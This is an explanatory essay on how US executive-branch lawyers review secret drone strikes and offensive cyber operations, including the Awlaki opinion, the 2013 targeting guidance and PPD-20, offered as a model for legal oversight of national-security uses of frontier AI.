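# Internal legal review as oversight of national security uses of frontier AI

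## Who judges the legality of secret operations

In the United States, the people who judge whether a secret military or intelligence operation is lawful are mostly lawyers in the executive branch, which also plans and carries out the operation. Their assessment of whether a proposed operation or tool is lawful is called internal legal review. They give their advice before a drone strike, a commando raid or an intrusion into a foreign computer network goes ahead, usually without a judge or legislator reviewing the proposal first. On the most consequential proposals, the senior lawyers of the national security agencies confer in an interagency group that its members call the Lawyers Group.

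In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC), proposed a similar kind of review for high-stakes government uses of artificial intelligence. Her models were the processes for targeted killing and offensive cyber operations. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction.

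Deeks described three uses of AI that show the stakes. The Defense Department uses it to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, potentially, for targets. AI also increasingly drives cyber operations, so an American tool and a foreign one could clash and escalate towards war before any person made a decision. Deeks also expected AI to be used before long in the Situation Room, where the president and senior officials handle crises. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI, NSM-25, set safeguards for some high-stakes uses. President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026.

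### Why the work falls to executive lawyers

A court can rule only when someone brings a case, and people harmed by a secret operation often live abroad and may never learn who was responsible. If someone does sue, judges can dismiss the case without deciding whether the government broke the law. They may find that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. They may also find that the dispute is a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, or that a trial would expose state secrets.

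In *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era*, Hathaway (2021) counted eight suits in which members of Congress tried to make presidents comply with the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute that requires reports to Congress on hostilities and limits how long they may last without its approval. Courts dismissed the suits. Hathaway, a Yale law professor who worked in the Pentagon general counsel's office in 2014 and 2015, thinks such dismissals matter more than the cases in which judges reach the merits but accept the executive's judgement without testing it. The high point of judicial resistance is still the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing private steel mills during the Korean War. Judges have, however, ruled on the detention of terrorism suspects, and a special court approves applications for foreign intelligence surveillance.

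Congress has more tools than the courts because it can legislate, withhold money and hold hearings. But its members rely on the executive for information, as Deeks pointed out in a lecture summarised in Handrinos's *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026). Even members of the president's party can lack information. Newsday reported that Republican leaders said they had no advance notice of the raid of 3 January 2026 that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Three months earlier, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had to write to the Secretary of Defense to ask for any legal opinion on the military's strikes against suspected drug boats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*.

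Legislators also have a political reason to hold back. When a president cites a threat based on information the White House cannot fully share, legislators who resist take the blame if the threat proves real. *Deliberative Constitutionalism in the National Security Setting* (DeRosa and Regan 2018) describes this dilemma, which Mary DeRosa saw firsthand as the NSC's legal adviser from 2009 to 2011.

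### The participants

The general counsels, or chief lawyers, of the Defense Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, sit in the interagency group. Each can tell the head of their own agency that a proposal is unlawful and can raise objections with the other lawyers, but none can bind another agency. By Hathaway's figures, the Defense Department has about 10,000 lawyers, some eighty of them in the general counsel's office, while the NSC's legal adviser had a handful.

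The legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, brings the view of the uniformed services. At lower levels, judge advocates (uniformed military lawyers) advise the commanders who will give the orders. *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, a Just Security article by two former government lawyers, explains that Congress has passed a law forbidding anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with that advice.

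The State Department's legal adviser usually leads on international law, including whether the United States may use force on another country's territory at all, which usually depends on a claim of self-defence. The same office works with the Pentagon's general counsel on war powers and handles much of the notice to Congress and allies. This division of labour is only habit, and the George W. Bush administration gave the Justice Department a share of the international law work.

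The NSC's legal adviser convenes the group, generally chooses its topic and leads the discussion, but cannot decide between competing legal views. A president may overrule a cabinet officer on a point of law, but the president's staff may not. *Staying Left of Boom* (2021), a paper on the NSC's role, attributes the staff's influence to the president's direction and the persuasive authority that comes with being close to the president.

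The remaining participant is the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small part of the Justice Department. In DeRosa and Regan's account, it is the one the others most want to persuade. Its authority goes back to the Judiciary Act of 1789, under which the attorney general advises the president and the executive agencies on the law. The attorney general delegates that task to OLC. The office's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) describes its advice as "controlling" and says that on questions unlikely to reach a court, this advice "may effectively be the final word".

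Agencies treat OLC opinions as binding by convention, though Hathaway notes that lawyers dispute whether they are binding in any stricter sense. The opinions do not bind courts or Congress, and the president remains legally superior to the office. In February 2025, President Trump put part of the convention into Executive Order 14215, which makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling on all executive branch employees and bars employees from advancing a contrary interpretation "as the position of the United States". The two former officials in Just Security read this as the end of independent legal assessment in the agencies. The order's wording is narrower than that, since a lawyer could still argue the other side before the attorney general has ruled, though few may want to.

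An opinion also protects the people who act on it, for two reasons given in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. First, due process bars the government from punishing someone for an act it told them was legal. Lawyers call this defence entrapment by estoppel. Second, a Justice Department that prosecuted people for trusting its predecessor's advice would make its own advice worthless. Attorney General Eric Holder had agreed at his confirmation hearing that waterboarding was unlawful, but in office he declined to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within OLC's guidance on interrogation.

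### From draft to decision

Suppose a president wants to strike an armed group in a country where American forces have not fought before. The White House asks the responsible combatant command, the military headquarters for that region, for a concept of operations, which sets out the mission, its objective and the forces it needs. Judge advocates at the command work on the plan during drafting, and Pentagon lawyers then review it. If the legal issues are settled, the matter may go no higher than a staff attorney. Hathaway recalls that a Pentagon lawyer with the Syria portfolio spoke to the policy officials on the Syria desk at least daily, and that most questions were resolved in such conversations.

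This proposal is new, so it goes to the interagency lawyers' group. The Pentagon's general counsel can bring it there, or several members can encounter it at the same time because their agencies are already debating the policy. The lawyers talk by secure video link, ask the agency closest to the facts to find any that are missing, and sometimes question intelligence analysts. They look for consensus, which in the Obama years they often recorded in a "non-paper", an unsigned and often undated summary of a few pages with almost no footnotes. A single agency could in theory hold up a position by objecting, and the group rarely overruled an agency that objected.

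If the lawyers cannot agree, they may set the question aside, settle the part they agree on, or ask OLC for a formal opinion. DeRosa and Regan say that asking OLC is divisive and can be slow, and that the agency asking may not like the answer. OLC normally asks each side for a detailed memorandum and lets each reply to the other. A second deputy then checks the draft before the head of the office reviews it. OLC's lawyers are supposed to give their best understanding of the law rather than defend the plan as advocates, and when they find a plan unlawful they try to suggest a lawful alternative.

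Events can shorten this process. According to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), OLC's 22-page opinion on the Maduro raid was addressed to the NSC's legal adviser and dated 23 December 2025. OLC relied on facts "briefed to us on December 22, 2025", according to a passage quoted by KEYT. It wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war in the constitutional sense, the test for acting without Congress, but did not reach that conclusion itself. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* criticises this departure from earlier practice at length.

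Lawyers advise on the proposal, but others decide whether to approve it. It goes first to the Deputies Committee, the second-ranking officials of the main departments, then to the Principals Committee of cabinet members, and, for a matter this large, to the NSC with the president in the chair. Legal review takes place alongside the policy discussions, and lawyers have sometimes received the papers only hours before a meeting. By the last meeting, the NSC's legal adviser can usually report a common view on whether the plan is lawful and, where it raises concerns, how to change it.

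Little of this sequence rests on statute. Congress created the NSC in 1947 and named its core members. Other statutes give the attorney general the advisory role that OLC exercises, protect the independence of judge advocates, and require a written presidential "finding" before a covert action. But no statute requires a president to convene the lawyers' group or consult OLC. The only formal basis DeRosa and Regan could find for the group was a classified directive by President George H. W. Bush on the review of covert action.

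Even the deputies and principals committees exist by presidential memorandum, which each new president can rewrite. President Trump rewrote it on his first day back in office. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) gives the NSC's lawyer a standing invitation to council and principals' meetings as a non-voting adviser, "unless specifically restricted", and does not mention the lawyers' group.

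By that summer, the NSC's entire full-time legal staff of about half a dozen people was gone, according to a Washington Post article that the Daily Herald ran as *White House blew past legal concerns in deadly strikes on drug boats*. An administration official responded that more lawyers than before were now working on NSC matters from the White House counsel's office. The president needed nobody's permission to make the change, whether or not the quality of legal advice suffered.

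### Legal, policy and technical review

Lawyers decide whether an operation is lawful, policy officials decide whether it should go ahead, and engineers test whether the technology works. If software marks vehicles in drone footage as probable military targets, a lawyer has to decide whether the law of war allows an attack based on such a mark, and whether some treaty or statute assumes that a human being will make the judgement. A policy official may still reject a lawful attack because it would anger an ally or start a wider war. An engineer measures how often the software mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher.

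Keeping legal and policy review separate matters because policy rules are easier to change. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which Congress requires every year, records that on 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's policy on direct action against terrorist targets and restored the one from his own first term. The administration still cited the same 2001 statute as its legal authority. A president can therefore remove a safeguard that exists only as policy without any lawyer changing an opinion.

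In practice the answers affect one another. States make customary international law partly through their conduct, so a policy choice about how to respond to a new kind of provocation can change the law for the next case. A lawyer also cannot judge whether an attack properly distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing the software's error rate, which only testing can establish. If nobody has run the tests, legal approval rests on an assumption about the software's accuracy.

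### Secrecy, accountability and deference

Three measures can be used to compare reviews of operations as different as a drone strike and a wiretap. One is secrecy, meaning who outside the executive branch can learn the lawyers' reasoning, and how soon. A bare statement that an operation was lawful counts for little on this measure, because nobody can check a conclusion without the argument behind it. The Obama administration never released the lawyers' group's papers, and outsiders pieced the reasoning together from speeches and testimony. The Trump administration released the Maduro opinion, heavily redacted, ten days after the raid (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). That was faster than usual, but too late to affect the decision.

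Accountability means that someone answers for an error, whether by losing a job, facing a court or explaining the mistake to Congress. Internal review can spread responsibility so widely that nobody answers for the error. The official who gave the order relied on legal advice, that advice may be in an unsigned paper, and an OLC opinion protects those who followed it. With AI, the company that built the system might also be at fault, a difficulty that Deeks calls "double unaccountability" in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book.

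For lawyers, as opposed to judges, deference means accepting the client's judgement instead of testing it. It is measured by how often lawyers refuse a proposal or make officials change it. This is the hardest of the three measures to apply, because refusals leave few public traces. A staff attorney who talks a policy desk out of an idea by phone produces no document. OLC's lawyers explain in their guidance that they may keep an opinion confidential when they have found a plan unlawful and the agency has dropped it, since agencies would otherwise stop seeking early advice. Approvals become public far more easily, because the operations prompt questions. One would therefore expect a public record full of approvals whether the lawyers were compliant or were strict but their refusals stayed secret.

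## Legal review of targeted killing

Targeted killing is the killing of a particular person whom officials have chosen in advance, usually with a missile fired from a drone. OLC's most fully reasoned public approval of such a killing concerns Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen. He was a cleric born in New Mexico who had joined al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. David Barron, then acting head of OLC, signed the opinion on 16 July 2010, and a drone strike killed Awlaki fourteen months later. The strike also killed Samir Khan, another American, whom officials said they had not specifically targeted, according to Gulf News' *Killing of Al Awlaki deemed 'lawful'*.

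### The Awlaki opinion

Barron had already approved a CIA strike on Awlaki that February. His six-page opinion, the Justice Department's *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi* (2010), dealt with the standing ban on assassination and Awlaki's constitutional rights. The July opinion, the Justice Department's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010), covered the military as well as the CIA. Much of it concerned a statute that makes it a crime for an American to murder another American abroad and contains no stated exception for soldiers or spies.

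Barron's answer depended on the word "unlawful". The statute takes its definitions from the ordinary federal laws on murder and manslaughter, which forbid only unlawful killing. Judges have long accepted that some killings are justified and so fall outside such laws. One such justification, public authority, protects officials properly carrying out their duties. The Supreme Court had pointed out in 1937 that without it, a speed limit would bind a policeman chasing a criminal.

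Barron also considered why Congress had passed the statute in 1994. Someone had murdered an American teacher in South Korea, and the chief suspect, an American colleague, had returned to the United States, where no prosecutor had jurisdiction. Barron concluded that Congress had wanted to close that gap and had not been thinking about military operations or the CIA.

Public authority covers a killing in war only if the killing is a lawful act of war, so Barron next had to show that the United States was at war with Awlaki. In September 2001 Congress had authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against the organisations behind that month's attacks. Barron wrote that a decision-maker "could reasonably conclude" that the Yemeni branch was part of al-Qaeda or was fighting alongside it. To address Awlaki's citizenship, he relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Supreme Court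 held that the same authorisation let the military detain an American who had fought for the Taliban. He reasoned that killing enemy fighters, like detaining them, is a normal part of war. He acknowledged that no precedent directly addressed the point.

Yemen was also a long way from the fighting in Afghanistan. Some scholars argued that the war could not extend to countries where the violence was less intense or prolonged. Barron responded that he had found no authority for a rule that an attack on an enemy's base in a new country could never be part of the original war. Little law supported either side, so Barron largely settled the matter by putting the burden of proof on the sceptics.

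Barron accepted that Awlaki probably kept some constitutional protection even in Yemen. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking a life without due process of law. To decide what process was due, Barron used the balancing test from the *Hamdi* case, which weighs what the individual stands to lose against the government's interest and the burden of more procedure. He concluded that a process without a judge was enough, so long as Awlaki posed a "continued and imminent threat", the most senior intelligence officials had reviewed the evidence, capture was infeasible, and the agencies kept checking whether it had become feasible.

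The evidence came from the agencies that proposed to carry out the strike. Barron was open about this, and repeatedly tied his conclusions to "the facts represented to us". He also wrote that those facts were sufficient without deciding which were necessary, so a later official cannot tell from the opinion how much weaker the intelligence could be before a strike became unlawful. The opinion did not use "imminent" in its everyday sense, since Barron accepted that the government did not know precisely when Awlaki's attacks would come. OLC wrote of what a decision-maker "could reasonably conclude", and the Maduro opinion fifteen years later used similarly hedged wording.

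### In court

Awlaki's father, Nasser al-Awlaki, sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the suit that December. He held that the father lacked standing to sue on behalf of an adult son who had not tried to use the courts himself, and that the choice of military targets abroad was a political question. Bates called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling" because it meant that no court could review a president's decision to kill an American overseas.

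The families later sued senior officials for damages over the deaths of Awlaki, Khan and Awlaki's sixteen-year-old son Abdulrahman, who died in another strike two weeks after his father. In April 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer, unlike Bates, rejected the government's political-question argument. She also found that the complaint stated a plausible claim that the government had denied Awlaki due process. She still dismissed the case, because no statute provided for damages and she would not create a remedy herself in a matter of war and national security. No court has ruled on whether OLC's reasoning about Awlaki was right.

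Litigation did better at getting the opinion published. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for it, and a federal appeals court released a redacted version on 23 June 2014, as the Los Angeles Times' *Memo justifying drone killing of American Al Qaeda leader is released* (2014) reported. Members of Congress also applied pressure by threatening to derail Barron's nomination to a federal judgeship unless they could see his work, according to the First Amendment Coalition, a group that sued for the February opinion and received a copy with more deletions than text. The public read the legal case for killing Awlaki almost four years after Barron made it and nearly three years after Awlaki's death.

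### A nomination under the 2013 guidance

The Awlaki opinion dealt with one man, but by 2013 the Obama administration wanted a standing procedure for strikes away from recognised battlefields. On 22 May that year it adopted *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (White House, 2013), usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance. The guidance separated legal review from policy review. As a matter of policy, it set a preference for capture over killing and ruled out killing as punishment or as a substitute for a trial.

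An agency that wanted to carry out strikes first needed an operating plan. The plan had to set out the objectives, how long the authority would last, its basis in international law, and the strike and surveillance equipment the agency might use. The agency's general counsel reviewed the plan and sent the conclusions to the NSC's legal adviser, who consulted lawyers elsewhere as needed and reported to the Deputies Committee. The principals then considered the plan, and the president decided.

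Once a plan was in place, the agency could nominate a person. Its general counsel had to confirm that the person would be a lawful target. The agency then compiled a profile from the available intelligence and had to point out any gaps or contradictory reports. An interagency group of counterterrorism officials met to look for missing material. The National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses intelligence on terrorism for the whole government, wrote a separate assessment.

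Every nomination also needed a legal review. The NSC's legal adviser and the nominating agency's general counsel always had to consult the Justice Department, and other agencies' lawyers depending on the case. If the nominee was an American, the Justice Department had to produce its own legal analysis. A nomination moved on to the deputies only if it could lawfully go ahead.

The deputies came from eight departments and agencies, including the State Department, which carried out no strikes itself. They had to ask whether they could be confident that the nominee posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", taking into account credible information that cast doubt on it. They also asked whether something short of killing would reduce the threat, and how the strike would affect American interests in the region. Each department then submitted its principal's position.

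If the relevant principals all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing once the president knew of the plan, but could not delegate that decision. The president decided when the principals disagreed or when the nominee was American. Officials reviewed everyone on the list once a year, and any deputy could propose removing a name at any time.

Even after a name was approved, the agency needed near certainty, except in "extraordinary circumstances", that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Officials also had to conclude that capture was infeasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. The operating agencies wrote the procedures for assessing near certainty. They had to report to the NSC staff within 48 hours of a strike, with an estimate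 of the dead and wounded and a description of any collateral damage. They also had to notify members of Congress.

Lawyers from other agencies reviewed the plan and the proposed target. The people conducting the strike decided whether they were nearly certain that it would not harm non-combatants, which was the finding that mattered most to bystanders. The guidance did not count as a non-combatant anyone the United States could target as part of an enemy force, as a direct participant in hostilities or in national self-defence. The near-certainty rule therefore did not protect a bystander whom the agency mistook for a fighter.

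The guidance allowed departures from its rules. For a "fleeting opportunity" against an approved target, the agency could send the president a special plan after review by its general counsel. In extraordinary cases, the agency's head could propose a strike outside the guidance, including one against someone who threatened only another country's people. Each proposal needed a separate legal review and had to comply with the law. Everything else in the guidance was policy, which the president could set aside, and the guidance by its terms gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

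### The rules since 2013

President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. The new rules, classified secret (White House, 2017), covered counterterrorism strikes anywhere abroad but not force that a unit used in self-defense. Commanders could choose targets within "operating principles" for each place, though those principles kept the near-certainty standard for civilians, Middle East Eye reported when a redacted text was released. That standard may not have applied everywhere, since Just Security noted reports that Trump had approved looser rules for Somalia.

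In October 2022, President Biden replaced the earlier rules with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which moved decisions back to Washington. Miller's *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use* reports that a senior official described it to the Associated Press as a return to the rules at the end of the Obama years. It was stricter than the 2013 text on one point, requiring the president to approve every addition to the target list, whether or not the principals agreed. The rules covered every country except Iraq and Syria, according to Kokotakis's *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (2023).

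Those rules lasted until President Trump restored his own in January 2025. The following month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met commanders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive giving them more freedom to choose targets. Hegseth confirmed the story in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* by posting "Correct" on social media. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that senior officers could now order strikes without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. It was unclear whether the other regional commands received the same directive.

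The White House's 2026 report to Congress on its legal and policy frameworks still lists the restored first-term policy as current. Counterterrorism strikes in late 2026 therefore appear to run under the 2017 rules, with whatever extra latitude the unpublished 2025 directive added. Africa Command says that military lawyers still examine the intelligence behind a planned strike. But commanders no longer need case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. That approval process had brought individual names before lawyers from the State and Justice Departments. The lawyers who still review strikes work for the command that wants to carry them out. In the same month, Hegseth defended firing the services' top judge advocates by saying that he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief".

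### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone killed an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. Drone operators followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours and thought the water containers he was loading held explosives. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters had investigated.

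Nobody had nominated Ahmadi. The military treated the strike as self-defence against an imminent attack, which the 2017 rules did not cover and which a military command normally authorises by itself. There was no profile marking the contradictory evidence, no consultation with the Justice Department, no interagency meeting and no vote by deputies or principals. Any legal advice the commander had came from within the military chain of command.

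After the strike, Central Command conducted a full review, followed by another from Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had played no part in the strike. In November 2021 Said reported that the strike had broken no law, including the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch. He recommended, among other things, a team inside the strike cell to challenge its assumptions. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

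The strike never went through anything like the 2013 procedure, so it was not a failure of that procedure. A slower process might well have revealed that Ahmadi worked for an American aid group. But the case shows a limit of any legal review. The test under the law of war is whether the commander reasonably believed, on the information available, that the target was lawful, and a reasonable belief can be wrong. The conclusion in Barron's opinion on Awlaki likewise rested on facts that others supplied. A lawyer who applies the right rule to a mistaken identification will approve the strike, whether the mistake came from a drone operator or from target-selection software.

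### Official and independent counts

Estimates of how often such mistakes kill civilians differ widely. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, estimated between 380 and 801 civilian deaths for the same period, so even its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest. The government argued that it had intelligence that outsiders lacked. The Bureau drew on local reporting and fieldwork, which the government could seldom match in places where it had no troops. Differing definitions of a non-combatant probably explain part of the gap too, since a man whom villagers described as a farmer might appear in a classified file as a fighter.

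The current official series covers less, because the statute behind it requires the Pentagon to report each year only on civilian casualties from military operations, which leaves out CIA strikes. An Obama-era requirement for yearly figures would have included them, but Trump ended it in 2019. For 2024 the Pentagon reported two civilians killed and two injured. For 2025, its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* gives 153 killed and 243 injured. All were hit in three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025, during a campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of the country. One strike, on the fuel port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people.

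The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 killed and 467 injured in the same campaign, according to The Intercept (2026), and an official told the outlet that the Pentagon's figures were "lowball numbers". The counts may differ partly because the military was still assessing fifteen other incidents in Yemen, and probably also because of its methods. For the three strikes it confirmed, the military interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, and relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports. The same document lists no civilian deaths from the boat strikes, and Zahn (2026) wrote in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that dozens of victims from 2025 remained unaccounted for.

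Official totals also grow when the military reopens old cases. In 2025 Africa Command accepted that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 had killed a teenage boy, as well as the woman and child whose deaths it had already acknowledged. Information from civil society groups prompted the new assessment. Such work needs staff, and Hegseth has reportedly cut the office that works on reducing civilian harm (Associated Press, 2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* recounts that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department in breach of its own policy on civilian harm and of federal law. The annual report nevertheless states that every operation in 2025 followed the government's best practices for protecting civilians.

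The three Yemen strikes were part of an air campaign against what the military calls a declared hostile force, not attacks on named individuals. The 2013 procedure would not have applied to such a campaign in a declared war zone, so the jump from two deaths to 153 does not show that looser rules led to more deaths. The figures do show how many people are killed in strikes that go through no nomination process. Somebody has to decide which strikes need the fuller review, and the strikes that killed the most civilians in recent years did not get it.

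### Arguments over the procedure

In 2013, the Obama White House published a summary of its guidance and defended written standards as a way to "formalize and strengthen" the review of strikes. They are better defended as a way to give several agencies a chance to object. According to CBS News, a leaked Pentagon study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 found that seven decision-makers had to approve each strike and that any one of them could stop it. The 2013 guidance gave objectors less power, because a principal who objected could only send the case to the president. But it still required the official who wanted the strike to argue for it before departments with other interests.

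The procedure also left inspectors and congressional committees a record to check later, consisting of the profile, the legal conclusions, the written decision and the report after the strike. Critics inside the government objected to the time this took. The official who spoke to Air Force Times said military leaders felt that White House involvement under Biden had slowed strikes on targets that might soon move. An NSC spokesman promised an end to "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). Speed matters here, but a Defense Department official who saw advantages in the change also told CBS News that it raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

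Outside critics concentrated on the word "imminent". Officials could call a threat imminent without knowing when or where an attack would happen, and adding "continuing" removed most of the remaining time limit. The 2017 rules loosened the test further by allowing force, even without an imminent threat, against a terrorist group "engaged in ongoing hostilities" with the United States. In *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, the ACLU attacked this standard as loose enough to cover a broad range of unnamed groups. The Intercept (2016) complained that the 2013 text did not explain what kind of intelligence was enough to justify a killing. That is a fair criticism of the released version, although redactions may hide part of the answer.

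Secrecy made these definitions hard to challenge while they were in use. The full 2013 guidance came out in August 2016, the 2017 rules in 2021 and the 2022 rules in 2023, each time after lawsuits by the ACLU and the New York Times. The first Trump administration would not even admit that its rules existed until a court ruled against it in September 2020, and Trump had left office before anyone outside the government could read them. Matt Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, argued when the 2013 text appeared that publishing such standards helps national security by building public confidence, in remarks that Human Rights First circulated. If he was right, the earlier secrecy had a cost for the government as well. The problem has not gone away. In February 2026 there were reports of new drone strikes on al-Qaeda in Yemen that officials denied, according to Sterman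 (2026), in *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*

Publication would still leave the executive branch judging its own cases. President Obama raised this problem in a speech the day after the guidance took effect, and discussed two possible remedies, neither of which was adopted. He said a special court to authorise lethal strikes would bring in a third branch of government but raise serious constitutional problems. He thought an independent oversight board within the executive branch might add bureaucracy without winning more public trust.

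## Legal review of cyber operations

An offensive cyber operation breaks into someone else's computers or networks to disrupt, alter or destroy something there. Since 2012, presidents have used two different systems for approving such operations. Under President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, other agencies reviewed proposals and the president had to approve the riskiest ones. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which delegated more of these decisions to the Defense Department. (Trump restarted the numbering in his second term, which is why the AI memorandum of 2026, NSPM-11, has a lower number.)

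Lawsuits made the drone rules public, but Directive 20 came out through a leak. EPIC (2013), a privacy group, had asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act soon after Obama signed it in October 2012. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, refused. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the full text in 2013, but Memorandum 13 is still secret.

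### Directive 20

The leaked text, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious harm to U.S. foreign policy or the U.S. economy. The rule covered spying as well as sabotage. But the head of the agency proposing the operation decided whether such consequences were likely.

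For less risky operations, agencies had to coordinate with one another during planning, including with the State and Justice Departments where appropriate. A working group run by the NSC staff considered unsettled policy questions and could pass them to the deputies and then the principals, but it did not direct operations. The NSC staff separately led reviews of legal questions. If agencies disagreed, for example because a State Department lawyer thought a Pentagon plan unlawful, the staff could refer the dispute to the agencies' chief lawyers or to the Justice Department.

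Directive 20 also required the government to obtain consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects, or that hosted the American computers used in it. It made exceptions for military actions the president had approved, self-defence with notice afterwards, and cases where the president found a strong need to go ahead without consent.

Some operations could move faster. In an emergency, a department head could act without the president's approval, but only to prevent imminent loss of life or damage with a lasting national impact, and only if the response was itself unlikely to have significant consequences. The agencies could also prepare standing criteria for responding to persistent hacking, which the president would have to approve.

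The directive required agencies to report to the president each year on how well their operations had worked, but it required no report to Congress or the public. Until the deputies agreed on a communications strategy, officials had one approved statement, that all American activities in cyberspace were consistent with a strategy published in 2011.

### Memorandum 13 and the Biden review

The best official description of Memorandum 13 is one sentence in a speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel. Ney (2020) said in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Lin (2022) collected most of the other known details in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*. A member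 of the Joint Staff had said that whoever received the delegated authority could make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise fall to the NSC. The officer added that some decisions would always stay with the president, but gave no details.

By March 2022 the Biden administration was reviewing the memorandum, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. Much of the dispute concerned third countries. To shut down a Russian server, Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, might have to break into a machine in a country that is not involved in the conflict and may not know the server is there. The State Department wanted more say over whether to warn such countries. The Washington Post, quoted by Lin, reported that the Pentagon had been able to override State's objection without explanation and without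 the White House's knowledge.

In May 2022 the State Department and the Pentagon reached an agreement giving State more opportunity to weigh in on cyber operations. According to the Post, the Pentagon would also have to tell State and the White House why it was going ahead with an operation. President Biden had not yet signed the agreement when CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* appeared. In July a White House official was still describing the review's aims to Defense One (2022).

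The final outcome is not public, but Memorandum 13 seems to have survived in some form. In December 2025, the second Trump administration planned to revisit it along with other policies, according to PYMNTS's summary of Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). Since the text is classified, the president could revise it without anyone outside the government knowing.

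### The lawyer's questions

Ney gave his speech to Cyber Command's lawyers in March 2020. Just Security's *The Defense Department's Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* called it the most significant public statement on the subject by a Trump administration official up to that time. In Ney's account, the lawyer starts a review by asking what the target system is for, where it is, how American operators will get in, what they will do to it, and which civilians or public services depend on it. The operators supply most of the answers, so the lawyer relies on the client for facts as much as in reviewing a drone strike.

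The lawyer then looks for domestic authority. Ney found plenty in the president's constitutional powers, the 2001 authorisation of force against terrorists, and newer statutes on cyber operations. The operation must also stay within the president's specific orders and Memorandum 13.

Reviewers next consider statutes that might forbid the operation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into or damage other people's computers. It has an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention the military. Ney argued that Congress had wanted to protect government and bank computers from hackers and had shown no intention of restraining the armed forces. He cited, among other authorities, a 1937 Supreme Court decision on wiretapping by federal agents. That decision's example of a speeding policeman had also supported the opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki.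 Both times, executive lawyers read an unwritten exception for the government into a criminal law, and no court tested the result.

The lawyer must also decide whether the operation is a traditional military activity or a covert action, which has its own rules on presidential approval and reporting. Congress largely settled this in 2018 by classifying secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities.

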